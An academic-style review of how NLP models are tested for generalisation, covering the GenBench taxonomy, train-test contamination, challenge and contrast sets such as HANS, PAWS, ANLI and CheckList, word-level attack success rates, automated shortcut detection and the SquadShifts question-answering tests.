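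A prompt contains far less adaptation data than a tuning set, which complicates the comparison. If "not" appears in 10% of a dataset's hypotheses, a model tuned on MultiNLI's 392,702 rows would be trained on about 39,000 such hypotheses. A prompt with 16 demonstrations would contain 1.6 on average, and would have about a 19% chance (0.9^16) of containing none. A dataset can therefore differ from the test data in a way that does not show up in a given prompt. Weber and colleagues drew new demonstrations for every test item, which makes it more reasonable to attribute their results to the dataset as a whole.

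In a related paper, *The ICL Consistency Test*, the same three authors (Weber, Bruni and Hupkes, 2023) used the other reference. They again gave the models demonstrations, but classified the shift as an assumed one between pretraining and test data. They explained that researchers can neither inspect nor control the training data of most large models, and assumed that very little of it resembles their classification prompts. The change of label makes sense, because this test varies the design of the prompt, whereas the earlier experiment varied the dataset that the demonstrations came from. But very similar prompts can therefore be labelled "covariate" or "assumed", so a reader has to check which distributions the researchers compared.

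### When the prompt names the task

A change of task is normally a concept shift, which GenBench calls "label shift". In one of Hupkes and colleagues' examples, the same sentence is labelled "negative" in sentiment classification and "positive" (meaning toxic) in toxicity detection, so a model that receives only the sentence cannot give both answers.

A prompt can solve the problem in the same way as the product name in "mascara: it doesn't run", by adding the missing information to the input. If *i* is the instruction and *s* the sentence, the input is now the pair (*i*, *s*), and one rule covers both tasks:

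p(y | i, s)

In a prompted system, the instruction is part of the input, so switching from sentiment to toxicity classification changes only which instructions appear. What would otherwise be a concept shift is therefore a covariate shift, or no shift at all if the training data contained both instructions.

This works only as far as the instruction specifies the rule. The prompt "Is this review positive?" states the task but does not specify how to label lukewarm reviews. For the stricter readers, who count those reviews as negative, the concept shift remains until the developer adds their standard to the prompt. The rule the model learned from its training text also has to match the rule used to assign the labels. In everyday writing, people may answer "yes" to something that is merely likely, while the standard for entailment in an NLI dataset is stricter.

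Researchers cannot easily tell from outside whether the conversion has succeeded. Annotators following GenBench's online guide assign a label shift whenever tuning adds new parameters, because these parameters almost always learn new labels. A label shift can also occur without new parameters, but to establish this a researcher has to check, for example, that the pretraining corpus did not contain questions in the form of the task.

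All this makes GenBench's cross-task category less useful. Hupkes and colleagues describe how its meaning changed over about ten years. At first, researchers trained one model on several tasks and tested whether the tasks helped each other. After pretraining became common, they tested how well a pretrained model adapts to a new task, usually with a random split for that task. With prompting, the model is given many tasks without any task-specific training.

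Pretraining consists of predicting text, so every prompted classification could count as a cross-task test. But a large web corpus probably contains exercises and quizzes that resemble the test, so perhaps none should. The category is still clear for instruction-tuned models whose training tasks are public, such as the one Wei and colleagues tested on held-out NLI datasets. Hupkes and colleagues note that studies of such models could easily compare results with and without the extra tuning, but that few do.

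### Evaluation cards for three settings

Hupkes and colleagues ask researchers to publish an evaluation card with each generalisation experiment. This is a small table with the five axes, on which they mark the values that apply. To see what the cards look like for prompted models, let the earlier item about bakers carrying bread stand for a test set of photo captions like those in SNLI. A developer wants to know whether a system can handle captions. The first system is a model tuned on MultiNLI, which contains no captions. The second is a model prompted with 16 demonstrations from MultiNLI, and the third receives only a question. The second system needs two columns, one for each choice of reference:

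| Axis | Tuned | 16 demonstrations, as adaptation data | 16 demonstrations, with an empty training set | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | practical | practical | practical | practical |
| Generalisation type | cross-domain | cross-domain | cross-task | cross-task |
| Shift type | covariate | covariate | assumed | assumed |
| Shift source | natural | natural | natural | natural |
| Shift locus | finetune train–test | finetune train–test | pretrain–test | pretrain–test |

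Calling the shift "covariate" relies on GenBench's convention that a change of domain leaves the task the same. The shift's source counts as natural even for the prompted systems, where the developer has wrapped each pair in a question, because under GenBench's guide preprocessing of this kind doesn't count unless the experiment is about it.

The two middle columns describe the same prompts, model and score. Suppose the developer takes the demonstrations from SNLI instead. If demonstrations count as adaptation data, the test is in-distribution and needs no card, but if the training set is treated as empty, the card does not change. One researcher could therefore report the result as ordinary accuracy and another as evidence of generalisation.

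The card for the tuned model also omits the label shift between pretraining and tuning that results from the model's new output layer. A study comparing several pretrained models would mark this shift as well, and the card has room for both shifts. For the zero-shot system, a developer who knows the instruction-tuning data could use it as the reference instead. If that data included SNLI, the captions would hardly be a new domain. Hupkes and colleagues acknowledge that models increasingly have more stages than the three in their scheme, and say that the taxonomy can accommodate more.

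### What GenBench's review counted

Hupkes and colleagues also used the taxonomy to survey what researchers had tested. After a preliminary reading, they searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-processing papers, for titles and abstracts with any form of "generalisation" or "generalise". They removed papers that used the word in another sense, tested only on random splits, or combined text with images or other media. One annotator assigned each paper a value on every axis, and a second checked the values. If the two could not agree, a third joined them.

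The preprint covers 449 papers and 619 experiments. The published version, whose abstract appears on GenBench's website, gives the number of experiments as over 700, so the preprint's percentages may not match it exactly:

- Cross-domain tests are the largest generalisation type, with more than 30% of the total.
- Fairness is the motivation in only 3%.
- Almost half use naturally occurring shifts, and 11% use fully generated data.
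- The vast majority study covariate shift.

Most experiments compare a training or tuning set with a test set. Experiments that compare pretraining data directly with test data are among the rarest, though their share grew over the last five years the review covers. The evidence behind the taxonomy therefore comes mainly from models trained or tuned for a task.

The search method affects some of these figures. Hupkes and colleagues suspect that it missed work on fairness, and cross-lingual studies that use the word "transfer". It would also miss a study of prompt wording whose abstract mentions only "robustness" or "consistency", so the review probably undercounts the work on prompted models up to 2022.

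More worryingly, the share of assumed shifts increased, and most of them occur in tests that go directly from pretraining to test data. Hupkes and colleagues think the main cause is large general-purpose training corpora, many of which are not public. For the same reason, only cross-task tests are common among these pretraining-to-test studies, because a researcher who wants to test a new domain or a suspected shortcut needs to know what the model has already seen.

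### Assumed shifts in practice

Researchers sometimes assume a shift because general knowledge of language makes it plausible. Sometimes they assume one because the training data is secret, as with many models tested on BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks. In other cases they have the data but publish no extensive analysis of it, and Hupkes and colleagues put the GPT-3 paper in this group.

Later work has the same difficulty. Kumar and Mishra's survey of large models lists accuracy on "designated out-of-distribution datasets" as a standard measure. This label makes sense relative to a particular tuning set, but a prompted model may never have used that set, or may have been trained on both it and the out-of-distribution set during pretraining. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025), a study of publicly shared models, draws no conclusions from its comparison of in-domain and out-of-domain results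 because most of the models' authors had not reported their training data.

A stand-in for the training data is sometimes good enough. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) uses a public database of master games to decide which positions a model has probably seen often. Its unfamiliar positions are randomly generated with many pieces, because so many arrangements are possible that any one is very unlikely to have appeared in training. Sorting mistakes should do limited harm, since a model that had seen some of the "unfamiliar" positions would probably score higher on them, making the gap between the two groups look smaller than it is. This argument assumes that seeing a position does not make the model worse at it, which nobody can check without the training data. The method is also harder to apply to ordinary prose, where a new sentence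 may closely paraphrase an old one.

Some researchers choose a different reference. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) looks at natural changes in the prompts people send to deployed models, which it can measure without labels. *At the Edge of Understanding* has a known reference for its toy test, but for larger models it also treats jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) as out-of-distribution.

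Hupkes and colleagues also raise, without endorsing it, the more basic objection that when a model has been trained on an enormous amount of English, its inputs in practice may so rarely be new that most of its uses are close to in-distribution. They reply only that researchers who believe this about their own setting should say so and explain why. The objection is hard to evaluate without measuring the overlap between training and test data.

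### Test items in the training data

Contamination means that a model's training data includes test items or close copies of them. It became a bigger problem when different people started to choose the training data and the test data. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* that test designers used to specify both. Now developers choose the training data and often keep it private, while evaluators choose the test data and often publish it.

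Test items can get into training data in several ways. Developers may collect web pages that contain a published test set. The test may use text that was already public, as the reading test SQuAD does with Wikipedia. Evaluators also send test items to a company's model, and the company may store them and later train on them. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues examined 30 developers' leading models, using results released before September 2024, and found enough information to judge the overlap between training and test data for only nine. Developers had made the training data public for four of these and had published an analysis of the overlap for the other five.

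OpenAI reported strong results for GPT-4 on programming problems from the site Codeforces and stated that there was no contamination. Others then found that the model solved all ten of the pre-2021 problems they tried and none of the more recent ones.

Strictly speaking, contamination does not remove a distribution shift. GenBench's guide notes that leaked items are mixed with a lot of other text, so the pretraining distribution as a whole still differs from the test distribution. A test set can therefore be out-of-distribution even when the model has already seen its items. Researchers who assume a shift usually also assume that the items are new to the model, and they need to check these two assumptions separately.

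The simplest check is to search for exact matches. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, built an index of 46 terabytes of web text and looked up 24 benchmarks, or standard test sets. They cut each test entry into overlapping strings of 50 characters and calculated

η = strings found in the corpus / all strings in the entry

An entry is "clean" if η is below 20%, "dirty" if it is 80% or more, and "suspicious" in between. Twelve of the benchmarks had noticeable contamination, up to 40% for SQuAD. For reading tests, Xu and colleagues searched for the passage rather than the question, so the SQuAD figure does not mean the corpus contains the answers to 40% of the questions.

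Developers can remove the matches they find. For *K2-Horizon* (2026), a set of open models, the developers searched all their training data for eight-token sequences that also occur in a benchmark item, then extended each match as far as it would go. They found few matches, and 84.6% of these came from two related benchmarks, MMLU and MMLU-Pro. They acknowledge that this method misses paraphrased or translated items.

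The number of missed items can be large. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's public training data for "semantic duplicates", training examples that teach a model enough to solve a test item, even if worded differently. They used embeddings to find similar pairs in 1% of the pretraining data and all of the later training data, then had a language model judge a sample of the pairs. They found duplicates for 76% of the problems in a Codeforces test set and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicate pairs.

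They then tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the held-out half, which had no duplicates in the training data. It hardly changed on a related benchmark, but this comparison is weak because the model scored close to chance there. When duplicates made up only 4 in 10,000 training examples, their estimate of the natural rate, accuracy on MuSR's held-out items still rose by 10 to 11 points. They found no natural duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data, so the experiment shows what contamination at this rate can do but does not explain Olmo 3's own MuSR score.

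The gain on the held-out items matters most for the taxonomies. Like a high score on a random split, it may not carry over to similar material from elsewhere. A prompted model can gain in this way without anyone deliberately tuning it for the benchmark. An evaluator who sees no demonstrations in the prompt may record the experiment as zero-shot and pretrain–test, even though the model has effectively had a tuning set for that benchmark.

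A leak does not always inflate scores. *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data* (2024) compared models trained further on the test texts, without labels, with models trained on other texts from the same source. It found no evidence that training on the test texts inflated scores across 25 classification tasks and three models (BERT, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B). For classification, the more serious risk is therefore probably that the labels leaked too. Searching only for the passage, as was done for SQuAD, cannot show whether they did.

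Evaluators who cannot inspect the training data have three other options, and Zhang, Klyman and colleagues describe weaknesses in each. They can check whether a model assigns a higher probability to a test set in its published order than in a shuffled one, but a developer could train the model to hide this sign of having seen the test. They can keep the test private, but then others have to trust the evaluators' judgement of its quality. Or they can write new items after the model's training ends, which works until the next model trains on more recent data.

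## Challenge sets, contrast sets and edited inputs

Researchers who can read a model's tuning data can look for spurious correlations in it and build challenge sets to test whether the model relies on those correlations. In GenBench's terms, most challenge sets are generated covariate shifts between tuning and testing, so they are better for finding the cause of a failure than for estimating how common it is.

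### How crowdsourced data acquires artefacts

An annotation artefact is a pattern that the data collection method leaves in a dataset. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) looked for artefacts in SNLI and MultiNLI, where crowdworkers wrote a true, a possible and a false sentence for each premise. The researchers suspected that the workers used simple recipes to save time. In one example, the premise is a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks to two men. The true sentence replaces the details with "at least three people", the possible one adds a purpose (she wants to provide for her family), and the false one contains "not".

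To find such patterns, they calculated how strongly each word goes with each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) p(label)) ]

This quantity, pointwise mutual information, is above zero when the word and the label occur together more often than they would by chance. "Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were strong signs of contradiction. "Outdoors" and "animal" were signs of entailment in SNLI, probably because the instructions to workers gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example answer. Length also gave information about the label, since half of the SNLI hypotheses with 12 or more words were neutral.

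No single word identifies many examples of a label. The most common of MultiNLI's top five contradiction words appeared in only 7.6% of contradictions. To measure the words' combined effect, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on counts of words and neighbouring word pairs in the hypotheses alone. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, where always choosing the most common label gives 34.3%, and 53.9% on the MultiNLI genres it was trained on. Entailment is a relation between two sentences, so a classifier that reads only one of them should do no better than always choosing the most common label.

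They then divided the test items into those this classifier got right ("easy") and those it got wrong ("hard"). The best full model they tested scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones, so it had learned something beyond the artefacts, but less than its overall score of 86.5% suggested.

Deleting the offending items does not solve the problem. If a developer removes every contradiction that contains "no", the remaining examples with "no" are mostly neutral or entailed, and the word becomes a clue to those labels instead. Replacing the crowdworkers with a language model does not solve it either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well on inference data written by language models. Classifiers trained on one model's data did much better on other models' data than on SNLI,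 so text from different models may share patterns that differ from those in crowdworkers' writing. The crowdworkers' patterns are still easy to detect in SNLI, where *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the top signs of contradiction.

### How tuning turns an artefact into a shortcut

Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, explain why tuned models often come to rely on artefacts. Ordinary tuning minimises the average loss over the *n* training items:

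J(θ) = (1/n) Σ loss(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

A rule that works for most items lowers this average quickly, and the few items that contradict the rule have little influence on it.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, for example, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted the MultiNLI training items whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise. The label was entailment in 2,158 of them and something else in 261, so a model that always answered "entailment" for such items would be right 89% of the time. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could label those correctly with a second shortcut based on negation.

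Suppose a model gave the correct label a probability of 0.1 on each of the 261 exceptions. The loss on each would be about 2.3, but together they would add only about 0.0015 to the average loss over MultiNLI's 392,702 training rows. Tuning therefore does very little to correct the rule.

### HANS and PAWS

To find out whether models had learned this rule, McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a test set for natural language inference. Here is one of its items:

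| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The judge called the lawyer. | The lawyer called the judge. | non-entailment |

Every word of the hypothesis is in the premise, so the overlap rule gives entailment. But the premise only establishes that the judge called. The lawyer may or may not have called back, so the hypothesis does not follow. HANS merges neutral and contradiction into "non-entailment", because the difference between them is often unclear in items like this.

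HANS tests three related rules:

| Rule | The premise supposedly entails | Item on which the rule fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. → The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. |
| Constituent | any complete clause or phrase in it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. |

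A program filled each of 30 sentence templates with 1,000 sets of words. The rule gives the right answer for half of the templates and the wrong answer for the rest. A model that always answers "entailment" therefore scores 50%, and all its errors are on the non-entailment examples.

The four models that McCoy and colleagues trained on MultiNLI came close to this pattern. They were nearly always right when the answer was entailment, but their accuracy was mostly below 10% when it was not. BERT did best overall, but it scored 0% on items in which the subject and object swap places, compared with about 84% on MultiNLI. McCoy and colleagues doubt that BERT lacked the necessary grammar, since another study had found it good at matching verbs to their subjects. They think MultiNLI gave it too little evidence that grammar matters for inference.

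Adding 30,000 HANS-style items to the training set, about 8% of its original size, gave BERT a high HANS score without lowering its MultiNLI score. The improvement did not always extend to new sentence types. When the added items excluded entailed passive sentences but included similar ones that were not entailed, BERT scored 0% on the entailed ones, apparently because it had replaced one shortcut with another.

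Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, tested the same weakness in paraphrase detection. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York" contain the same words but mean different things. Such pairs are scarce in Quora Question Pairs (QQP), where only about 1,000 of the 400,000 pairs contain two questions with exactly the same words, and 80% of those are paraphrases.

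"PAWS: Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling" introduces sentence pairs for testing paraphrase detection, made by swapping words within a sentence and keeping the results that a language model scored as natural. For the pairs based on Wikipedia, the paper also uses translation into German and back, which changes the word order but usually keeps the meaning. Five people judged whether each pair was a paraphrase. BERT tuned on Quora Question Pairs (QQP) scored over 90% on QQP but 33% on the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. About 31% of those pairs are paraphrases, so BERT did little better than a program that calls every pair a paraphrase. With 12,000 PAWS pairs added to the training data, it reached 85%. A model that ignores word order failed to learn from the same examples.

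### Items written to fool a model

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) had people search for a model's weaknesses, whereas HANS and PAWS require a guess about which shortcut the model uses. The dataset, ANLI, was built in three rounds. In each round, writers received a short passage and a target label, and tried to write a hypothesis that a tuned model would misclassify. They saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and could try up to five times in the first round and ten in the later ones. Other people then checked the label. After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new items for the next round.

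The test sets contain only confirmed model errors, so the first round's model, a BERT tuned on SNLI and MultiNLI, scores 0% on the first test set. About 18% of the items written in the first round produced confirmed errors. This fell to between 8% and 9% in the later rounds, which used stronger models.

A model's ANLI score also depends on which model the writers were trying to fool. In the second round, they targeted RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT. After tuning on similar data, RoBERTa scored about 91% on MultiNLI and BERT about 86%, but on the second-round test set RoBERTa scored only 19.3%, while BERT scored 32.6%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. Ranking models on such a test can therefore be unfair to the targeted model.

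Human writers also left some artefacts in the data. When Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on all their data, including ANLI, it scored 48.9% on ANLI's second test set. A version given only the hypotheses scored 46.3%, so the full model may have gained almost nothing from the passages.

### Contrast sets and their consistency score

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed a test that does not depend on any particular model. Experts take an item from an existing test set and make small changes that usually reverse the right answer. For example, where a film review says "it all fails miserably to create any meaningful connection", they change it to say that the film creates a deep connection. Most of the text, including any artefacts, stays the same, so a model that relies on those artefacts will tend to repeat its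 first answer.

The original item *x* and its edited versions form a set. If C(x) is that set, a model passes only if it answers every item correctly:

pass(x) = 1 if ŷ = y′ for all (x′, y′) in C(x), and 0 otherwise

Here y′ is the correct answer to the edited item x′, and ŷ is the model's answer. A model's contrast consistency is the share of sets it passes. Unlike ordinary consistency, it requires the answers to be correct.

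Experts made contrast sets for ten datasets. A thousand edited items usually took about a week of one person's time. These are four of the results for models that were at or near the best of their day:

| Dataset | Original items | Edited items | Contrast consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP (counting and arithmetic from a passage) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
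| English parsing (what a phrase attaches to) | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The rows cannot be compared, partly because some sets have more items to get right than others. The parsing result is the most revealing. In "They demanded talks with great urgency", the last phrase describes the demanding, but in "They demanded talks with local US commanders" it describes the talks. There are only two plausible answers, so a consistency of 17.3% means that the parser hardly ever changed its answer when the phrase changed.

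Gardner and colleagues stress that contrast sets can reveal a failure but cannot confirm success, because experts can write only a few of the possible edits. Likewise, a model that passes HANS has avoided the shortcuts that the test's designers thought of, but may still use others.

### CheckList's three types of test

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, borrowed a method from software engineering, where developers test each function of a program separately. Their tool, CheckList, has users list the abilities that a task needs, such as understanding negation or coping with typing errors, and write up to three types of test for each:

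| Test type | What the tester does | Example | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | writes simple items with known answers | "I didn't love the food." | negative |
| Invariance | makes a change that should not matter | replaces "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline | same answer |
| Directional expectation | makes a change with a known effect | adds "You are lame." to the tweet | no more positive than before |

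A template such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" produces hundreds of sentences from three short word lists. Invariance and directional tests do not need labelled data.

In late 2019, Google's commercial sentiment service failed 76.4% of the items in a simple negation test, 20.8% in a test that changed locations, and 34.6% in a test that added negative phrases. A BERT model tuned on short film reviews had 92.7% accuracy on its ordinary test set but failed 84.8% of sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", compared with 7.2% for RoBERTa.

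Some of the failures result more from the test than from the model. BERT and RoBERTa both failed on over 95% of sentences such as "This aircraft is not private", which should be neutral. Their training data had no neutral label, so Ribeiro and colleagues counted an answer as neutral if the probability of "positive" was between one third and two thirds. The models had never learned to give such answers to neutral statements, so these failures reflect a change in the labelling rule more than a problem with negation.

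### Whether the items are simply harder

A model that uses no shortcut might still do badly on a challenge set because the items are difficult. HANS is harder than MultiNLI for people. Crowdworkers scored 76% on HANS, compared with 92% on MultiNLI in an earlier study, although three linguists scored 97% on HANS.

McCoy and colleagues reply that the pattern of errors matters more than the total. The crowdworkers were right on 75% of the items whose answer was entailment and 77% of the others. The models' accuracy was nearly perfect on the entailment items and mostly near zero on the others. The overlap rule predicts this one-sided pattern, which difficulty alone would not explain.

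For contrast sets, Gardner and colleagues compared people's scores before and after the edits. On IMDb, people scored 94.3% before and 93.9% after, so the edits had barely made the reviews harder, yet BERT lost almost ten points. On Quoref, which tests what pronouns and names refer to, people lost 6.8 points and the model lost 15.1, so some of the model's loss may be because the edited items were harder. The people tested were the researchers themselves, but none answered items they had written.

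Zhang and colleagues removed PAWS pairs on which fewer than four of the five judges agreed, which makes it less convincing that individual judges agreed with the majority on over 95% of the final pairs. A modest amount of extra training data raised BERT from 33% to 85%, which is better evidence because such a gain would be surprising if the pairs were too hard for it.

The objection is strongest for ANLI, which deliberately selects difficult items. An expert judged that 58% of a sample of its items required outside knowledge or reasoning about facts, such as knowing that Rwanda has no coast. A model can fail these items because it lacks the knowledge, so a low ANLI score is weak evidence that it relies on a shortcut.

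### How later tuned models did on the same tests

Most of these results come from models that are small by later standards. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) checked which of these results still held. They recorded the training and test datasets used in 177 papers on robustness from 2020 to 2022, then narrowed these down to 13 popular training sets, which left 101 pairs of training and test data. They tuned 19 models, from 60 million to 13 billion parameters, three times on each training set.

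Fourteen of the pairs were no longer hard, because at least one model scored over 90% on ordinary test data and lost no more than three points on the out-of-distribution data. A small model was often enough. For example, models tuned on MultiNLI did well on SNLI. Gupta and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using these pairs to study robustness.

The challenge sets gave a more mixed picture. For each set, Gupta and colleagues reported the best score among models with at least 85% on ordinary test data, and the gap between that model's two scores:

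| Challenge set | Best score | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb contrast set, edited reviews | 95.7 | 0.3 |
| HANS, lexical overlap | 98.9 | −6.8 |
| HANS, constituent | 71.2 | 21.1 |
| HANS, subsequence | 70.3 | 21.9 |
| ANLI, third round | 49.6 | 42.5 |
| PAWS, Quora pairs | 50.9 | 42.2 |

At least one model got nearly all of the word-swapping items in HANS right, whereas BERT got them all wrong in 2019. The other two parts of HANS remained difficult. The best score on the constituent items was 71.2%, and if that model got all the entailed items right, it got only about 42% of the non-entailed ones right. The PAWS score is worse than it looks, because a program that always answered "not a paraphrase" would get about 69%. These are the best results from many models, so a typical model would do worse, and different models may have achieved them.

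Better training data seems to help. Gupta and colleagues tuned the 11-billion-parameter T5 model on WANLI, a newer inference dataset they consider higher quality. The model scored only 78.3% on WANLI's own test items, but its accuracy did not drop much on any part of HANS.

Tests of basic skills still exposed large gaps. All the models scored over 89% on Quora's duplicate questions, but accuracy on the 53 CheckList tests for that task was as low as 51%. Larger models generally did better, but on several tests accuracy fell by ten points from one model size to the next size up. Models with 13 billion parameters from the newer Llama 2 family did no better than T5.

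More recent tuned models in this size range show similar weaknesses. Korakakis and colleagues reported in 2025 that a three-billion-parameter T5 scored 78.9% on HANS and 51.2% on PAWS after ordinary tuning. Their remedy first uses a very small model to find the training items that contradict the shortcuts, on the assumption that these are the ones it gets wrong. Then, during training, it mixes the internal representation of each typical item with that of an exception that has the same label:

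z = (1 − λ) f(x_typical) + λ f(x_exception), with λ between 0 and 0.5

This raised the scores to 84.5% and 65.1%. The much larger models that Boglioni and colleagues tuned on SNLI also did far worse on PAWS than on SNLI, so size alone has not removed the problem for tuned models.

### Early results from prompted models

Gupta and colleagues also ran contrast sets on Flan-T5, a model with 11 billion parameters, using prompts with an instruction and eight demonstrations. Its consistency was much higher than that of the 2020 models on four datasets, including IMDb, but not on BoolQ or DROP. Consistency was still low on every dataset except IMDb. Asking the model to explain its reasoning before answering did not improve consistency on any of them.

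Flan-T5's instruction tuning included training data for all but one of these tasks, so it could have learned the shortcuts in that data even though nobody had tuned it for one task alone. A second prompted model, Mistral-7B, failed most of the inference challenge sets, but it also scored below 70% on ordinary inference items, so its failures are hard to attribute to shortcuts.

Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, prompted a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 with a small sample of deliberately altered items and got 44.1% accuracy. When the model first rewrote each item in a cleaner form, accuracy rose to 51.7%. They did not report accuracy on the unaltered items, so it is unclear how much the alterations lowered it.

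Today's general models are much stronger than any of these, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The tests also need to be interpreted differently for prompted models. HANS tests for a shortcut that models learn from MultiNLI, and a model never trained on MultiNLI might fail the same items for another reason.

### Word-level attacks and their real success rate

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) introduced *TextFooler*, a word-level attack that automatically replaces words in an input with similar ones until the model changes its answer. The attack needs only the model's outputs, and it works on both text classification and natural language inference. The idea comes from image recognition, where changes too small for people to notice can make a model misclassify a picture.

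Researchers usually report the attack success rate. This is the share of correctly classified items for which the program finds an edit that changes the model's answer. The measure takes it for granted that the edit leaves the right answer unchanged. Gupta and colleagues therefore counted an attack as successful only if it met three conditions:

- The model's answer to the edited text is wrong.
- The right answer is the same as before the edit.
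- A separate classifier, trained to detect attacks, does not flag the text.

They applied five attack programs to samples of 100 items from MultiNLI and from a set of news articles, and used GPT-4 to judge whether the right answer had changed. With this check, *TextFooler*'s success rate on MultiNLI fell from 94.9% to 6% against one of the tuned models, a version of GPT-2. *DeepWordBug*, which changes letters rather than whole words, had the smallest drop on MultiNLI, averaging about 51 percentage points.

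Part of the drop reflects a real flaw in the old measure. For three of the five programs, about 40% of the edits to MultiNLI items changed the right answer, though this figure is rough because GPT-4 has an error rate of 10% to 20%. The rest of the drop depends on the detector, which was trained on *TextFooler*'s edits. The attack programs stopped as soon as the model's answer changed and did not try to evade the detector. An attacker who knew about the detector could keep searching for an edit that evaded it, so 6% is probably too low for such an attacker.

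### Finding shortcuts automatically

Except for ANLI, the tests above depend on someone suspecting a particular weakness. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated that step and also checked whether a model really uses each pattern. Their program works in four stages:

1. A language model reads training items without their labels and suggests surface patterns. It writes each one as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any item, such as whether the hypothesis contains a negation.
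2. The program runs the code on the training data and keeps the patterns that go with a particular label. Each association has to hold up in a second, separate part of the data.
3. For each remaining pattern, GPT-4o edits items to remove the pattern while keeping the right answer the same. A different language model checks the edits.
4. The confirmed patterns are used to sort the training data into groups for retraining.

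The third stage measures how much the tuned model's probability for the associated label changes:

Δp = p(label | edited item) − p(label | original item)

If removing "never" from a set of items clearly lowers the average probability of contradiction, the program reports that the model was relying on "never".

On MultiNLI, the program found ten patterns, including versions of the word-overlap and negation shortcuts that researchers had found by hand. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. In one pattern, the premise contained "always" or "every" and the hypothesis contained "never" or "no", which made the odds of contradiction ten times as high, but neither model relied on it. A strong artefact in the data therefore does not by itself show that a model has learned a shortcut.

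Sentiment data provided a check on the program. Words of praise go with positive labels, but they are part of the task, so the program should not count them as shortcuts. It had enough data to test 13 such patterns across two sets of film reviews and did not confirm any of them as shortcuts.

Retraining with the confirmed patterns raised BERT's HANS score from about 52% to 65%, and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.6%. A model that always answers "entailment" would score 50%, which is close to BERT's score before retraining. Ordinary tuning of BERT therefore still produces much the same shortcut seven years after HANS came out.

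The method can find only patterns that fit into a short piece of code, which excludes most differences in topic or style. Removing a pattern can also change other things about a sentence, and when an item has several patterns, the program usually removes them together. The measured effect is therefore an upper limit on what each pattern contributes. In a manual check of 100 edited items, 94 kept the right answer.

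Ravuru and Srivastava ran the causal test only on tuned classifiers, but they applied the first two stages to RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected answers for testing reward models, which score answers during the training of general models. Apologetic refusals were strongly associated with one side of the comparison in the safety part, as were length and formatting in other parts. Because they tested no reward model, they could not tell whether any relies on these patterns, but data of this kind could carry artefacts into a model that nobody has tuned for a single task.

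## Natural shifts between datasets

To estimate how often models fail on ordinary text, researchers test them on other datasets for the same task. For example, a model that learned to answer questions about Wikipedia passages might be tested on questions about product reviews. GenBench calls the differences between such datasets naturally occurring shifts. Two datasets usually differ in several ways at once, so the cause of a drop in performance is hard to identify.

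### SquadShifts and early tests of pretrained models

Much of this work uses SQuAD, a dataset of questions whose answers are stretches of text from an accompanying Wikipedia passage. Researchers score answers by F1, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, changed the source of the passages and kept almost everything else the same. They repeated SQuAD's collection procedure, with the same interface and instructions, on new Wikipedia articles, New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. These four test sets are known as SquadShifts. Miller and colleagues ran over 100 models from SQuAD's public leaderboard on them, and also answered about 1,000 questions from each set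 themselves:

| New test set | Average loss, models | Average loss, people |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 |

The models' scores on the new Wikipedia questions differed from their SQuAD scores by only 1.5 points on average, so years of competition on one test set had not inflated the scores much. The larger losses must therefore come mainly from the change of text. Human scores fell by at most 3 points, so the Reddit and Amazon questions were not much harder in themselves.

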